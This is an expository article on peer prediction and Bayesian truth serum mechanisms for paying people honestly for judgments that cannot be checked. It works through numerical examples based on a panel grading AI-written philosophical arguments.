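# Peer prediction and truth serum mechanisms for judgments without ground truth

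## Why is it hard to pay for honest judgments that nobody can check?

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum are rules for paying people for answers that nobody can check. Both compare each person's answer with other people's answers, or with predictions of those answers, and set the pay so that honest, careful work earns the most on average. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for uses such as reviews of products, papers and proposals. Prelec proposed the truth serum in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) for subjective judgments. Science and policy rely on such judgments, although no public test shows whether a person has given them truthfully. Economists and computer scientists call the general problem information elicitation without verification.

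In the simplest case, an organiser wants to know something and pays several people for their judgment of it. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, add two conditions: the participants care only about their pay, not about what the organiser does with their answers, and the organiser has no access to the truth when working out that pay. The second condition is common. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives examples: only the patient knows which side effects she felt, a government that drops a policy gets little evidence of what the policy would have done, and the outcome of a long-term forecast may not be known until everyone involved has died. Judgments of philosophical arguments are another example, since philosophers have no list of correct answers to check them against.

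The simplest contract is a flat fee and a request for honesty. As Lehmann points out, a flat fee gives a person no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and if forming a judgment takes any effort, she does best by skipping it. Paying per answer can make things worse. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, note that some people will then answer many questions just for the reward, without trying to be accurate. The organiser cannot tell which answers are guesses.

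### A grading panel

Suppose a company has an AI system write philosophical arguments and pays people, the graders, to judge whether each argument is sound or flawed. One argument in five is flawed. A grader who reads carefully spots a flaw with probability 0.6 and raises a false alarm on a sound argument with probability 0.1. Graders err independently given the argument's quality: if an argument is flawed, the fact that one grader missed the flaw tells you nothing about whether the next one will. (The numbers are invented, and real graders of philosophy may be less tidy.)

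A grader's *signal* is her private conclusion after reading, and her *report* is what she hands in, which may differ from her signal. Her *prior* is what she believes before reading, here a 0.2 chance that the argument is flawed, and her *posterior* is what she believes once she has her signal. Most of the theory assumes a *common prior*, meaning that all participants start with the same beliefs about how signals arise. On this panel, everyone knows the three numbers above.

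Suppose 200 of 1,000 arguments are flawed. A careful grader sees a flaw in 120 of the flawed arguments and mistakenly sees one in 80 of the 800 sound ones. If she is honest, she says "flawed" 20% of the time and is right in 120 of those 200 cases, so when she sees a flaw, her posterior probability that the argument is flawed is 0.6. A second honest grader, a peer with the same error rates, spots a real flaw with probability 0.6 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. The first grader therefore expects the peer to say "flawed" about the same argument with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. If she saw no flaw, her posterior is 80 missed flaws out of 800 clean readings, or 0.1, and she expects the peer to say "flawed" with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

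| Grader's signal | How often it occurs | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance an honest peer says "flawed" | Chance an honest peer says "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| No flaw | 80% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Seeing a flaw doubles the grader's estimate that her peer will say "flawed", from 0.20 to 0.40, but "sound" is still the more likely answer. This causes most of the problems with simple payment rules.

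Lazy work is also hard to notice on the panel. A careful grader gives the right verdict 84% of the time. Someone who marks every argument "sound" without opening it never catches a flaw but is still right 80% of the time.

### Four ways to get a wrong verdict

A grader may lie by reporting that work is sound when she has seen a flaw in it. She may be paid more for that report, or she may want to be nice or fear retaliation, as Miller and colleagues suggest of product raters. Incentives can address this problem directly by making the honest report worth more to her than the false one.

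A reviewer may not read the work at all, in which case she has no signal to report honestly. Incentives can also encourage reading, but making honesty earn more than lying isn't enough. A report based on reading has to earn more than the best uninformed report, by enough to make up for the effort of reading.

A grader may try hard and still miss the flaw. Paying her can get the argument a second reading, but it does little if she is already doing her best. Using many graders makes up for individual errors. Out of a hundred careful graders, about 60 will mark a flawed argument as flawed and about 10 will mark a sound one as flawed, so the two results are easy to tell apart.

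Many graders may also miss the flaw for the same reason, say because fluent prose hides a shift in the meaning of a key word. The panel as set up excludes this kind of shared error, since its graders err independently. Suppose instead that careful graders catch two-thirds of the flawed arguments with probability 0.85 and the other third, the persuasive ones, with probability only 0.1. The average detection rate is still 0.6, but on a persuasive flaw a hundred honest, careful graders return about 10 "flawed" verdicts, the same number as for a sound argument. Hiring more of them doesn't help, and neither does paying them better, because they are already as honest and careful as pay could make them. To catch these cases, an organiser needs something from the graders besides their verdicts, or a different kind of grader.

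So incentives are a tool against lying and idleness. Even there, the tool is much easier to build when the truth eventually comes out.

### What the organiser could do with an answer key

If the company were going to learn a month later which arguments were flawed, it could ask each grader for the probability that an argument is flawed and later pay them by a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by stating the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if this is the only way to maximise it.

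The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, is the easiest to work with. If the grader states a probability *q* that the argument is flawed, she gets 1 − (1 − *q*)² when it turns out flawed and 1 − *q*² when it turns out sound. If she really believes the probability is *p*, her expected pay works out to

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what she states. It is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between her statement and her belief, so she does best by stating what she believes. A grader who saw a flaw puts the probability at 0.6. She expects 0.76 if she states that, and 0.60 if she pretends to have seen nothing special and states the base rate of 0.2.

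The same rule also rewards graders for reading the argument. A grader who doesn't read it does best by always stating 0.2, which earns an average score of 0.84. A grader who reads it will state 0.6 after finding a flaw and 0.1 after finding none, which earns an average of 0.88. The difference of 0.04 is small, but the organiser can scale it up, because multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive constant leaves it strictly proper. If reading an argument takes two dollars' worth of effort, one unit of score must be worth at least fifty dollars.

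With an answer key, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever anyone else reports, even if the organiser only checks now and then. Without a key, the organiser can only compare people with one another, so each person's best report depends on what the others report. Lehmann stresses this difference. A payment rule can then offer at most an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. In a *truthful equilibrium*, honesty is each participant's best choice as long as the others are honest. In an *uninformative equilibrium*, everybody reports something unrelated to the item, and still nobody gains by changing alone.

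### Paying for agreement

The obvious substitute for an answer key is another grader. Two people judge the same argument without talking to each other, and each is paid a dollar if their verdicts match.

Paying a grader a dollar for matching her peer fails on this panel. If she saw the flaw and expects her peer to be honest, she matches 40% of the time by reporting it and 60% of the time by writing "sound". If she saw no flaw, she matches 85% of the time by writing "sound". So "sound" is the better report whatever she saw, and she has no need to read the argument. Honest grading earns an average of 76 cents per argument against honest peers, while writing "sound" on everything earns 80. Once her peers work this out too, they all write "sound", and the company pays each of them the full dollar for every argument and learns nothing from the grades.

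Miller and colleagues describe the same problem for online sellers. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still thinks the next buyer will probably have a good one, so if she is paid for agreement, she keeps the bad experience to herself. The problem can arise even without a strong reputation. In their numerical example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and raters have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A rater who has a bad experience still expects the next report to be good with probability 0.54.

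Paying graders for agreement doesn't always punish honesty. If half the arguments on the panel were flawed instead of a fifth, a grader who saw a flaw would expect her peer to say "flawed" with probability 0.53, so honesty would just barely be an equilibrium. The rule fails when the important answer is rare and graders often miss it, which is a weakness in a scheme meant to find flaws.

Yet rewarding agreement has had one famous success, the ESP Game. Von Ahn and Dabbish describe it in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). They wanted descriptions of images on the web, which software could not then produce. The game's server pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image, and they score points when both type the same word. The players cannot communicate and are not asked to describe the image, but they do so because it is the only thing they have in common. In four months,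 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels. When 15 outside raters looked at sets of six labels, they said they would use about five of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it. According to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013), Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011.

The designers anticipated that a large group could reach the uninformative equilibrium by agreeing to type "a" on every image. Besides pairing players at random, they had recordings of earlier games ready to use as partners if such a scheme appeared. They also made each agreed word taboo for the next pair who saw that image, which pushed players towards less obvious words.

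The ESP Game rewards two players for typing the same word about an image, and it bans "taboo" words to push them toward more specific labels. The ban did not push them far enough. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that played without access to the image. It used only the taboo words to guess which word usually came next. Given "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". The program matched its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. Robertson and colleagues blame the reward. A player who can see that a tree is an oak gains nothing by typing "oak", since her partner is much more likely to type "tree" or "green". The program is like a grader who writes "sound" on everything, since both can often match other people's answers without examining what they are judging.

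Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved a formal version of this in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. They study every scheme in which two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are, a class called *output agreement*. Such schemes always have an equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on indefinitely. If the picture shows a woodcock but only one player can identify the species, the common knowledge is "bird". This explains why the ESP Game worked so well, since answers like "bird" and "car" are useful for image search.

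The result is discouraging for the grading panel. Each grader's signal is private and noisy, so whatever she concludes, her peer may have concluded the opposite. The graders' only common knowledge is the base rate, which makes "sound" the best guess for every argument. Paying for agreement might still catch an error so obvious that every reader is certain every other reader saw it, but finding such errors doesn't require a panel.

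Players who try to outguess each other may do even worse, and give a less accurate answer than their common knowledge alone would support. Waggoner and Chen give an example with two possible answers, A and B, and three possible situations. A is correct in the first, which has probability 0.40, and B is correct in the second and third, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. Player 1 can tell only whether it is the first situation, and player 2 can tell only whether it is the third. Suppose player 2 starts out honest, so she reports B in the third situation and A otherwise, when A is slightly more likely. If player 1 learns that it is not the first situation, she is certain that B is correct, but she says A because she thinks there is a 58% chance that player 2 will say A. Player 2 can foresee this, so she always says A too. As a result, both players report A even in the third situation, when both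 are certain that the answer is B.

A cleverer payment rule can avoid these problems to some extent, but only if the designer assumes something about who knows what. Waggoner and Chen also prove that without such an assumption, no rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium (one where each person's report is her single best choice) that reveals more than common knowledge. In the proof, one participant can tell two situations apart and nobody else can. The others behave identically in both, so each report she might make has the same expected pay in both. The report that pays best in one situation therefore also pays best in the other, and honesty cannot be her single best choice in both. In their 2013 draft, they name expert knowledge as the exact difficulty. On a panel, the expert is the only grader who can detect a subtle equivocation.

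Every rule that does better therefore depends on an assumption about the participants' information. The original form of peer prediction requires the organiser to know in advance how common flaws are, how often graders spot them, and how often graders raise false alarms.

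## How does peer prediction make honesty pay?

From those three numbers, the organiser can calculate how one grader's verdict should change its expectation of the next grader's. The chance that an honest peer says "flawed" is 0.40 after an honest "flawed" and 0.15 after an honest "sound". Miller and colleagues base their payment rule on this difference. They pay a grader for how well her report predicts her peer's, and a report can predict well even when the two don't match.

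The procedure has four steps:

1. Before grading starts, the organiser works out the two forecasts, 0.40 and 0.15.
2. The grader reads an argument and reports "flawed" or "sound". She never has to state a probability.
3. The organiser looks up the forecast that goes with her report.
4. The organiser picks another grader of the same argument and scores the forecast against that peer's report, using a proper scoring rule.

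The quadratic rule from the answer-key example, 1 minus the squared error, also works here, but it now scores a forecast of the peer's verdict rather than of the truth. When a grader reports "flawed", her forecast is a 0.40 chance that her peer will also say "flawed". If the peer does, the error is 0.60 and she earns 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The other cases work the same way.

| Grader's report | Forecast that the peer says "flawed" | Pay if the peer says "flawed" | Pay if the peer says "sound" |
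|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| "Sound" | 0.15 | 0.2775 | 0.9775 |

A grader who says "flawed" earns more when her peer says "sound", because "sound" is still the more likely second verdict even after an honest "flawed".

A grader who saw a flaw expects to earn 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.76 if she reports it, and 0.4 × 0.2775 + 0.6 × 0.9775 = 0.6975 if she hides it. A grader who saw no flaw expects to earn 0.8725 if she reports "sound" and 0.81 if she reports a flaw. Honesty therefore pays better whatever she saw, whereas paying a dollar for agreement made "sound" the better report in both cases.

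### Why honesty is the best reply

Suppose a grader's peer reports honestly. The grader is uncertain what the peer will report, and a strictly proper scoring rule gives her the highest expected score for the forecast she believes. She can't enter a forecast herself, but the organiser has already worked out what she would believe after each signal, so an honest report selects that forecast for her. A dishonest report selects a different forecast and lowers her expected score. The same reasoning applies to every other grader, so honesty is a strict equilibrium.

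Nothing in this depends on the quadratic rule or on having only two signals. Miller and colleagues illustrate it with the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. In their product example, a rater who has had a bad experience now expects −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for lying. (Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the organiser adds a constant to make the payments positive.)

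The proof assumes an honest peer, so it doesn't show what a grader should do if the others are idle or have agreed on an answer. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that some dishonest equilibria typically pay more than the honest one.

With two possible answers, the rule can also be seen as payment for agreement, with a bigger prize for agreeing on the rarer answer. The organiser can subtract from a grader's pay any amount that depends only on her peer's report without changing her incentives, since she can't affect that report. Suppose it subtracts 0.2775 whenever the peer says "flawed" and 0.84 whenever the peer says "sound". The grader then earns 0.3625 if both say "flawed", 0.1375 if both say "sound", and nothing if they disagree. With equal prizes, she should say "flawed" only if she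 thinks her peer will say it with probability above 0.5. These prizes lower that threshold to 0.275, halfway between her estimates of 0.15 after seeing no flaw and 0.40 after seeing one, so she does best by reporting what she saw.

### How big the reward is

The quadratic rule penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the grader's belief, so her penalty for lying in either direction is (0.40 − 0.15)² = 0.0625. More generally, if the organiser allows only certain forecasts, a person does best under this rule by choosing the one nearest to what she believes. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) state this result in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* and credit it to Friedman. The logarithmic rule lacks this property.

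The reward for honesty therefore depends entirely on how much a grader's signal tells her about her peer's. If *π* is the share of arguments that are flawed, *h* the probability of spotting a flaw, *a* the probability of a false alarm and *s* the overall share of "flawed" verdicts, the gap between the two forecasts is

*π*(1 − *π*)(*h* − *a*)² / *s*(1 − *s*).

On the panel, *π* and *s* both happen to be 0.2, so the gap is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25, and the reward is the square of the gap.

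Miller and colleagues call the underlying condition *stochastic relevance*: different signals must lead to different beliefs about the peer. They show that it fails only for a set of priors that has probability zero. But even a tiny gap between the beliefs satisfies the condition, and the reward for honesty is then almost nothing. If the graders caught 40% of flaws instead of 60%, the gap would shrink to 0.107 and the reward to 0.0115, less than a fifth of what it was. If all flaws were like the persuasive ones, which careful graders catch only 10% of the time, the gap would be zero, and so would the reward at any scale of payment.

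Peer prediction fails to reward honesty when a grader is scored against a figure that is statistically independent of what she observed. A recent example comes from *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), in which a team of AI agents designed incentives for a model of university grading. One of their proposals was a peer-prediction scheme that scored each grader against a figure computed without her own report. Leaving out her report is normal, but this figure was also independent of her observation. What she saw therefore didn't change her best guess about the figure, or the report that would score best. In a small test case, a grader who always reported the prior average scored −1.130, better than an honest grader's −1.348. Another agent, acting as reviewer, rejected the scheme. Koren warns that the mathematics in the draft is unverified, but the theory predicts this particular failure.

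### Paying for the reading

So far we have assumed that the grader has already read the argument. The mechanism must also reward reading, and on this panel it rewards reading much less than it rewards honesty. When her peers are honest, a grader who reads and reports honestly earns an average of 0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.8725 = 0.85, while one who writes "sound" on everything without reading earns 0.8375. The difference is 0.0125, a fifth of the reward for honesty, because reading changes her report only in the fifth of cases where she finds a flaw.

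As with an answer key, the organiser can scale up the scores. Miller and colleagues show that the multiplier has to exceed the cost of effort divided by the gain in score from making it. For the same two dollars' worth of effort, that is 2 / 0.0125, or $160 per unit of score, compared with $50 with an answer key. The multiplier is higher because a peer's verdict is a noisy stand-in for the truth. It also rises steeply as the task gets harder, to about $1,090 with graders who catch 40% of flaws.

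At $160 a unit, an honest grader would earn an average of $136 per argument, far too much for $2 of effort. The organiser can lower the average to $2 without changing the incentives by subtracting $134 from every payment. But a grader who says "sound" when her peer says "flawed" would then owe $89.60, and few people would agree to grade essays on those terms.

If graders can't lose money, the version with unequal prizes is cheaper. It pays $58 for agreeing on "flawed" and $22 for agreeing on "sound", and averages $19.60. Choosing the prizes to reward reading lowers the average to $10, with $40 for agreeing on "flawed" and $10 for agreeing on "sound". A grader who doesn't read then expects $8 whichever answer she always gives, so the extra $2 she expects from reading just covers the effort. The $10 average is still five times the cost of that effort. According to Kong and colleagues, Jurca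 and Faltings have studied how to minimise such payments in general.

Miller and colleagues also describe a way to balance the budget with three or more raters. Each rater receives her own score and pays another rater's, chosen so that she cannot influence it. These payments cancel out, so the company would pay only a fixed fee per argument. A rater can still lose money on a given argument, so Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit in advance.

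Larger payments can also offset bribes. Suppose a grader privately gains $10 whenever she calls an argument sound. She would collect that gain on 80% of arguments if she graded honestly, so calling every argument sound earns her an extra $2 per argument on average. The organiser has to cover this as well as the $2 cost of effort, which doubles the payment to $320 per unit of score.

This assumes that graders care only about their average pay. If they dislike risk, the scores no longer guarantee honesty, and larger payments make the problem worse. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each grader against several peers and paying the average, which removes some of the luck. Another option is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so a higher score only raises the chance of winning.

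### When a grader knows more than her verdict

The organiser's forecast has to match what the grader believes. So the two of them must share a prior, and the grader's verdict must capture everything she has learned that bears on her peer's verdict.

Suppose an unusually good grader finds a subtle equivocation. She is certain that the argument is flawed, but she thinks only one reader in ten will notice, so she puts the probability that her peer will report "flawed" at 0.10. If she reports "flawed", the organiser scores her on a forecast of 0.40, and her expected score is 0.82. If she reports "sound", the forecast is 0.15, which is closer to her own estimate, and her expected score is 0.9075. She therefore expects a higher score if she hides the flaw, even though she, her peer and the organiser all started with the same prior.

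Miller and colleagues recognise the problem. They give the example of an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who has her own view of a proposal and some idea of how the computer scientists will see it. If the organiser asks only for her own view, she will sometimes distort it to bring the forecast closer to what she expects of them. They propose asking about the extra dimension too, for instance by having reviewers rate a proposal from each discipline's perspective. On the grading panel, the organiser would ask both whether there is a flaw and how visible it is, and would need reliable forecasts for every combination of answers.

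Even one-dimensional information can cause problems if it is more fine-grained than the report form allows. A grader might be slightly suspicious of an argument or completely sure that it fails, but she can only write "flawed" or "sound". Miller and colleagues show that the organiser can still get honest coarse reports if there are only two kinds of item and a higher signal is always stronger evidence for one of them. They leave more complex cases open. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) study raters who observe a continuous signal and give one of two answers. They find that most of the equilibria of several well-known payment rules disappear in this setting.

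### When the organiser has the prior wrong

If the organiser knows the false alarm rate but misjudges how common flaws are or how often graders catch them, it computes the wrong forecasts. Each grader then chooses whichever forecast is closer to her own belief.

| What the organiser believes | Forecast after "flawed" | Forecast after "sound" | Gain from reporting a flaw instead of hiding it | Value of reading, at $160 per unit |
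|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flawed, 60% caught (correct) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.0625 | $2.00 |
| 30% flawed, 60% caught | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.0448 | $1.43 |
| 60% flawed, 60% caught | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.0125 | None |
| 25% flawed, 90% caught | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.0163 | None |

Honesty is fairly robust to errors in the base rate. If the organiser has the error rates right, honest reports still pay best when the organiser's estimate of the share of flawed arguments is anywhere from about 4% to 52%. The incentive to read the arguments is more sensitive to these errors. An organiser who believes 30% of arguments are flawed when the true share is 20% offers only $1.43 for $2 of effort, so a grader who works this out stops reading.

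The last row of the table probably shows the more realistic danger. The organiser is only slightly wrong about how common flaws are, but it overestimates its graders, so it expects a "flawed" verdict to be confirmed 70% of the time. A grader who saw a flaw thinks the chance is 40%, which is a little closer to 13% than to 70%, so she says "sound".

Theoretical results allow for some error in the assumed prior, but not much. *It Takes Two* (2024), which applies peer prediction to verification on blockchains, proves that the incentives still hold under a wrong prior if the error is small relative to the rule's margin. The main results of *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) assume that the organiser's estimate is already close to the common prior. Jurca and Faltings designed payments that tolerate small differences between the participants' priors, but more tolerance requires a larger budget, according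 to *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014).

### Where the forecasts could come from

The organiser needs only the two forecasts, which it could estimate from past verdicts without finding out which arguments were flawed. Suppose it has 1,000 old arguments with two honest verdicts each. The first grader said "flawed" about 200 of them, and the second agreed on 80 of those, so the forecast after "flawed" is 0.40. Of the other 800, the second grader called 120 flawed, so the other forecast is 0.15. Miller and colleagues similarly propose estimating the prior from past ratings. They sort products into nine types by the share of good ratings each type receives, and update the odds that a product belongs to each type as new ratings arrive. In their example, one good rating raises the predicted chance of another from 0.50 to 0.59, and a bad rating after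 that returns it to 0.50.

Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular. Past ratings can reveal the right prior only if people rated honestly without incentives, and in that case the organiser didn't need the mechanism. Suppose half of the panel's past graders wrote "sound" on everything. The organiser would then estimate forecasts of 0.20 after "flawed" and about 0.09 after "sound". A new grader who reads carefully, finds no flaw and expects her peers to be honest has a forecast of 0.15, which is nearer to 0.20. Her best report is therefore "flawed", even though she found no flaw. A grader who did see a flaw also says "flawed", so the company again learns nothing from the grades.

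An organiser could partly escape this dilemma by having people it trusts grade one batch very carefully and taking the forecasts from that batch. But it would then have to assume that the paid graders perform like the trusted ones and that next month's arguments are as hard to judge as this month's. An AI system that learns to write more persuasively would make the second assumption false. In 2012, Witkowski and Parkes knew of no practical application of the method, and they considered the need for a shared, known prior the most significant obstacle. With Prelec's truth serum, the graders must still share a prior, but the organiser no longer has to know it.

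## How does the Bayesian truth serum work?

Prelec's method gets its forecasts from the graders instead of the organiser. Each grader judges an argument "flawed" or "sound", then predicts what percentage of the panel will give each verdict. The organiser rewards verdicts that are more common than the panel predicted, and separately rewards accurate predictions.

An organiser who doesn't know the prior has to ask some second question. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, prove that verdicts alone can't support a truthful equilibrium for every prior the participants might share, and they credit an earlier proof to Radanovic and Faltings. On the panel, for example, the unequal prizes for agreement work only if the threshold for saying "flawed" lies between 0.15 and 0.40. If nine arguments in ten were flawed, the threshold would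 have to lie between 0.50 and 0.59. No single set of prizes works in both cases, so an organiser who doesn't know which case applies needs more information from the graders.

### The two scores

Suppose a large panel has judged an argument. Write *x̄ₖ* for the share of graders who gave answer *k*, and *ȳₖ* for the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. (To get a geometric mean, average the logarithms of the numbers and convert back.) Everyone who gave answer *k* receives the same information score:

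information score = log(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*).

An answer exactly as common as predicted scores zero. With natural logarithms, an answer twice as common as predicted scores 0.69, and an answer half as common as predicted scores −0.69. Because the score depends on how common an answer is relative to the predictions, a rare answer can score higher than a popular one.

The prediction score depends on the shares *yₖ* that the individual grader predicted:

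prediction score = the sum over all answers of *x̄ₖ* log(*yₖ* / *x̄ₖ*).

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. It applies the logarithmic scoring rule to the panel's answers, so a grader does best by predicting the share she really expects for each answer. Her total is the sum of this score and the score for her verdict. On a large panel her own answers barely move the averages, so she can treat her verdict and her prediction as separate decisions.

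The organiser uses none of the panel's three numbers in either formula.

### Why an honest answer should be surprisingly common

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the idea with the survey question "Have you ever exaggerated the deductions on your tax return?" They call people whose true answer is yes "rule benders" and the others "sticklers". Rule benders tend to think rule bending is more common than sticklers do, and both groups are aware of this difference.

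A rule bender thinks her own estimate of the number of rule benders is the best one available, or she would have changed it. She knows that the sticklers in the sample will give lower estimates and pull the average prediction below hers. She therefore expects "yes", her honest answer, to be more common than the sample predicts, and so to win. A stickler who reasons the same way expects "no" to beat its prediction. They can't both be right, but each still does best by giving the answer she believes in, like two students who disagree about an exam question.

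The argument relies on people treating their own view as evidence about other people's. Psychologists have found this pattern many times. In the original 1977 experiment, Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Students who agreed gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than those who refused. Psychologists first called this the "false consensus" effect and considered it a bias. Dawes later argued that it can be rational, because even one person's view is some evidence about what others think. The grader who sees a flaw and raises her estimate of "flawed" verdicts from 20% to 40% is reasoning this way.

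This is also how the method removes the incentive to side with the majority. A grader who saw a flaw still expects most of the panel to say "sound", which is why paying her for agreement made her hide the flaw. Under the truth serum, being in the minority doesn't matter. She expects "flawed" to get 40% of the verdicts and the average prediction to be lower, because some of her colleagues will have seen nothing and predicted 15%.

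### The scores on a large panel

For example, if an argument is flawed, 60% of a large honest panel will say "flawed" and predict that 40% of the panel will say "flawed". The other 40% will say "sound" and predict that 15% will say "flawed". If the argument is sound, 10% of the panel will say "flawed" and 90% will say "sound", with each group making the same predictions as before.

| | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score |
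|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed", when the argument is flawed | 0.60 | 0.270 | +0.80 |
| "Sound", when the argument is flawed | 0.40 | 0.690 | −0.54 |
| "Flawed", when the argument is sound | 0.10 | 0.165 | −0.50 |
| "Sound", when the argument is sound | 0.90 | 0.821 | +0.09 |

(The average predictions are geometric means, so they don't quite add up to one.)

A grader who saw a flaw believes there is a 0.6 probability that the argument is flawed. If she reports "flawed", her expected score is 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.50 = +0.28. If she reports "sound" instead, it is −0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.09 = −0.29. A grader who saw no flaw has an expected score of +0.03 for "sound" and −0.37 for "flawed". So whatever a grader saw, reporting it honestly is again her best choice if the other graders are honest.

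The scores also reward reading the argument. A grader who doesn't read it does best by answering "sound" and predicting 20%, which gives an average total of −0.14 when the other graders are honest. A grader who reads it and answers honestly averages exactly zero, because the panel's totals always sum to zero. Weaver and Prelec therefore describe the method as a zero-sum contest.

If grading an argument takes $2 of effort, the company would have to pay about $14.20 per unit of score, plus a fixed fee of $2 per argument to cover the effort. An honest grader who missed a real flaw would then owe about $13, whereas a grader could owe $89.60 under peer prediction with the same average pay. The loss is smaller mainly because a score against the whole panel depends less on luck than a score against one peer.

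### A sketch of the proof

An answer's information score can also be calculated by averaging over the panel. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by the share each colleague predicted. This gives the same result because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.

By Bayes' rule, each of these ratios is also the factor by which learning the grader's signal, in addition to her own, would multiply the probability a colleague gives to the true state. For example, suppose the argument is flawed and the grader reports "flawed". A colleague who saw the flaw thinks the argument is flawed with probability 0.6, and learning of a second sighting would raise this to 0.9, a factor of 1.5. Dividing the actual share of 0.60 by her prediction of 0.40 also gives 1.5. A colleague who saw nothing starts at 0.1, and learning of one sighting would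 raise this to 0.4, a factor of 4, which is also the actual share divided by her prediction, 0.60 / 0.15. Sixty per cent of the panel saw the flaw and 40% did not, so the score is 0.6 × log 1.5 + 0.4 × log 4 = 0.80, as in the table.

So a grader earns what she would earn if her report updated each colleague's beliefs and the organiser then scored the improvement with the logarithmic rule. Her report can change only the updated beliefs, not the ones her colleagues start with. Because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, she wants each colleague's updated beliefs to match what she would believe if she knew both her own signal and that colleague's. They match only if she reports her true signal.

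This shows that honesty is a strict equilibrium on an infinitely large panel. Cvitanić and colleagues show that the other strict equilibria are relabellings of it. For example, everyone could say "sound" when they see a flaw and "flawed" when they don't.

### Scores as a ranking of the graders

Prelec (2019), in the slides *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, states a further theorem. In the truthful equilibrium, a respondent's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gives to the actual distribution of signals in the population, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. The scores therefore rank respondents by the probability they give to the true state, even though nobody has asked for that probability and the organiser doesn't know the true state.

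The panel's totals match this. When an argument is flawed, graders who saw the flaw total +0.72 and the others total −1.08. The difference is 1.79, the logarithm of 6, and graders who saw the flaw give "flawed" six times as much probability as the others do (0.6 against 0.1). When the argument is sound, the totals are −0.73 and +0.08, and the difference is the logarithm of 0.9 / 0.4, the ratio of the probabilities the two groups give "sound".

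In an equivalent form that the slides also give, a person's total is, apart from another constant, the logarithm of the ratio of her answer's actual share to its share under the prior. On a flawed argument, "flawed" gets 60% of the verdicts against a prior expectation of 20%, and "sound" gets 40% against 80%. The organiser ranks the graders as if it knew these prior expectations, though it never learns them.

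Cvitanić and colleagues consider mechanisms that work for any prior and in which a person's equilibrium pay depends on beliefs only through the probabilities people assign to the actual state. They prove that every such mechanism ranks people by the probability they assign to that state. If the payment also meets certain smoothness and sensitivity conditions, it must be logarithmic, so the truth serum's payoffs are essentially the only option.

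The scores can rank graders wrongly when the distribution of signals doesn't determine whether an argument is flawed. The "state" in the theorem is only that distribution. Prelec therefore claims that the scores rank people by the probability they give to the truth only if the distribution determines the truth. Consider a persuasive flaw that only one careful grader in ten catches, on a panel that doesn't expect such flaws. The verdicts and predictions are the same as for a sound argument, so the graders who caught the flaw get −0.73 and those who missed it get +0.08.

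### What the theorem assumes

The panel must be so large that no individual's answers affect the averages. The participants must share a common prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Two participants must hold the same beliefs about everyone else's answers if and only if they have the same signal.

Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that some of the mechanism's assumptions are unrealistic. They doubt that people have a "prior" belief unaffected by their own opinion, and they note that in practice like-minded respondents make quite different predictions. They ran experiments partly for these reasons.

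Small differences in beliefs shouldn't matter much. If everyone else on the panel is honest and uses the 20% base rate, "flawed" is the better report for anyone who thinks the argument is flawed with probability above about 0.31. If a grader's own estimate of the base rate is between about 7% and 50%, her probability will be above that threshold when she saw a flaw and below it when she didn't, so she does best by reporting what she saw.

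Differences in expertise cause a more serious problem. The unusually good grader from the peer prediction example is certain that an argument is flawed but thinks only one reader in ten will notice. She expects the panel to behave as it does on a sound argument, so she expects to score −0.50 for reporting the flaw and +0.09 for hiding it. The truth serum removes the bias against a view its holder believes is rare, but it doesn't help someone who believes her view will be rarer than the others predict. An expert who sees what most people miss is often in that position.

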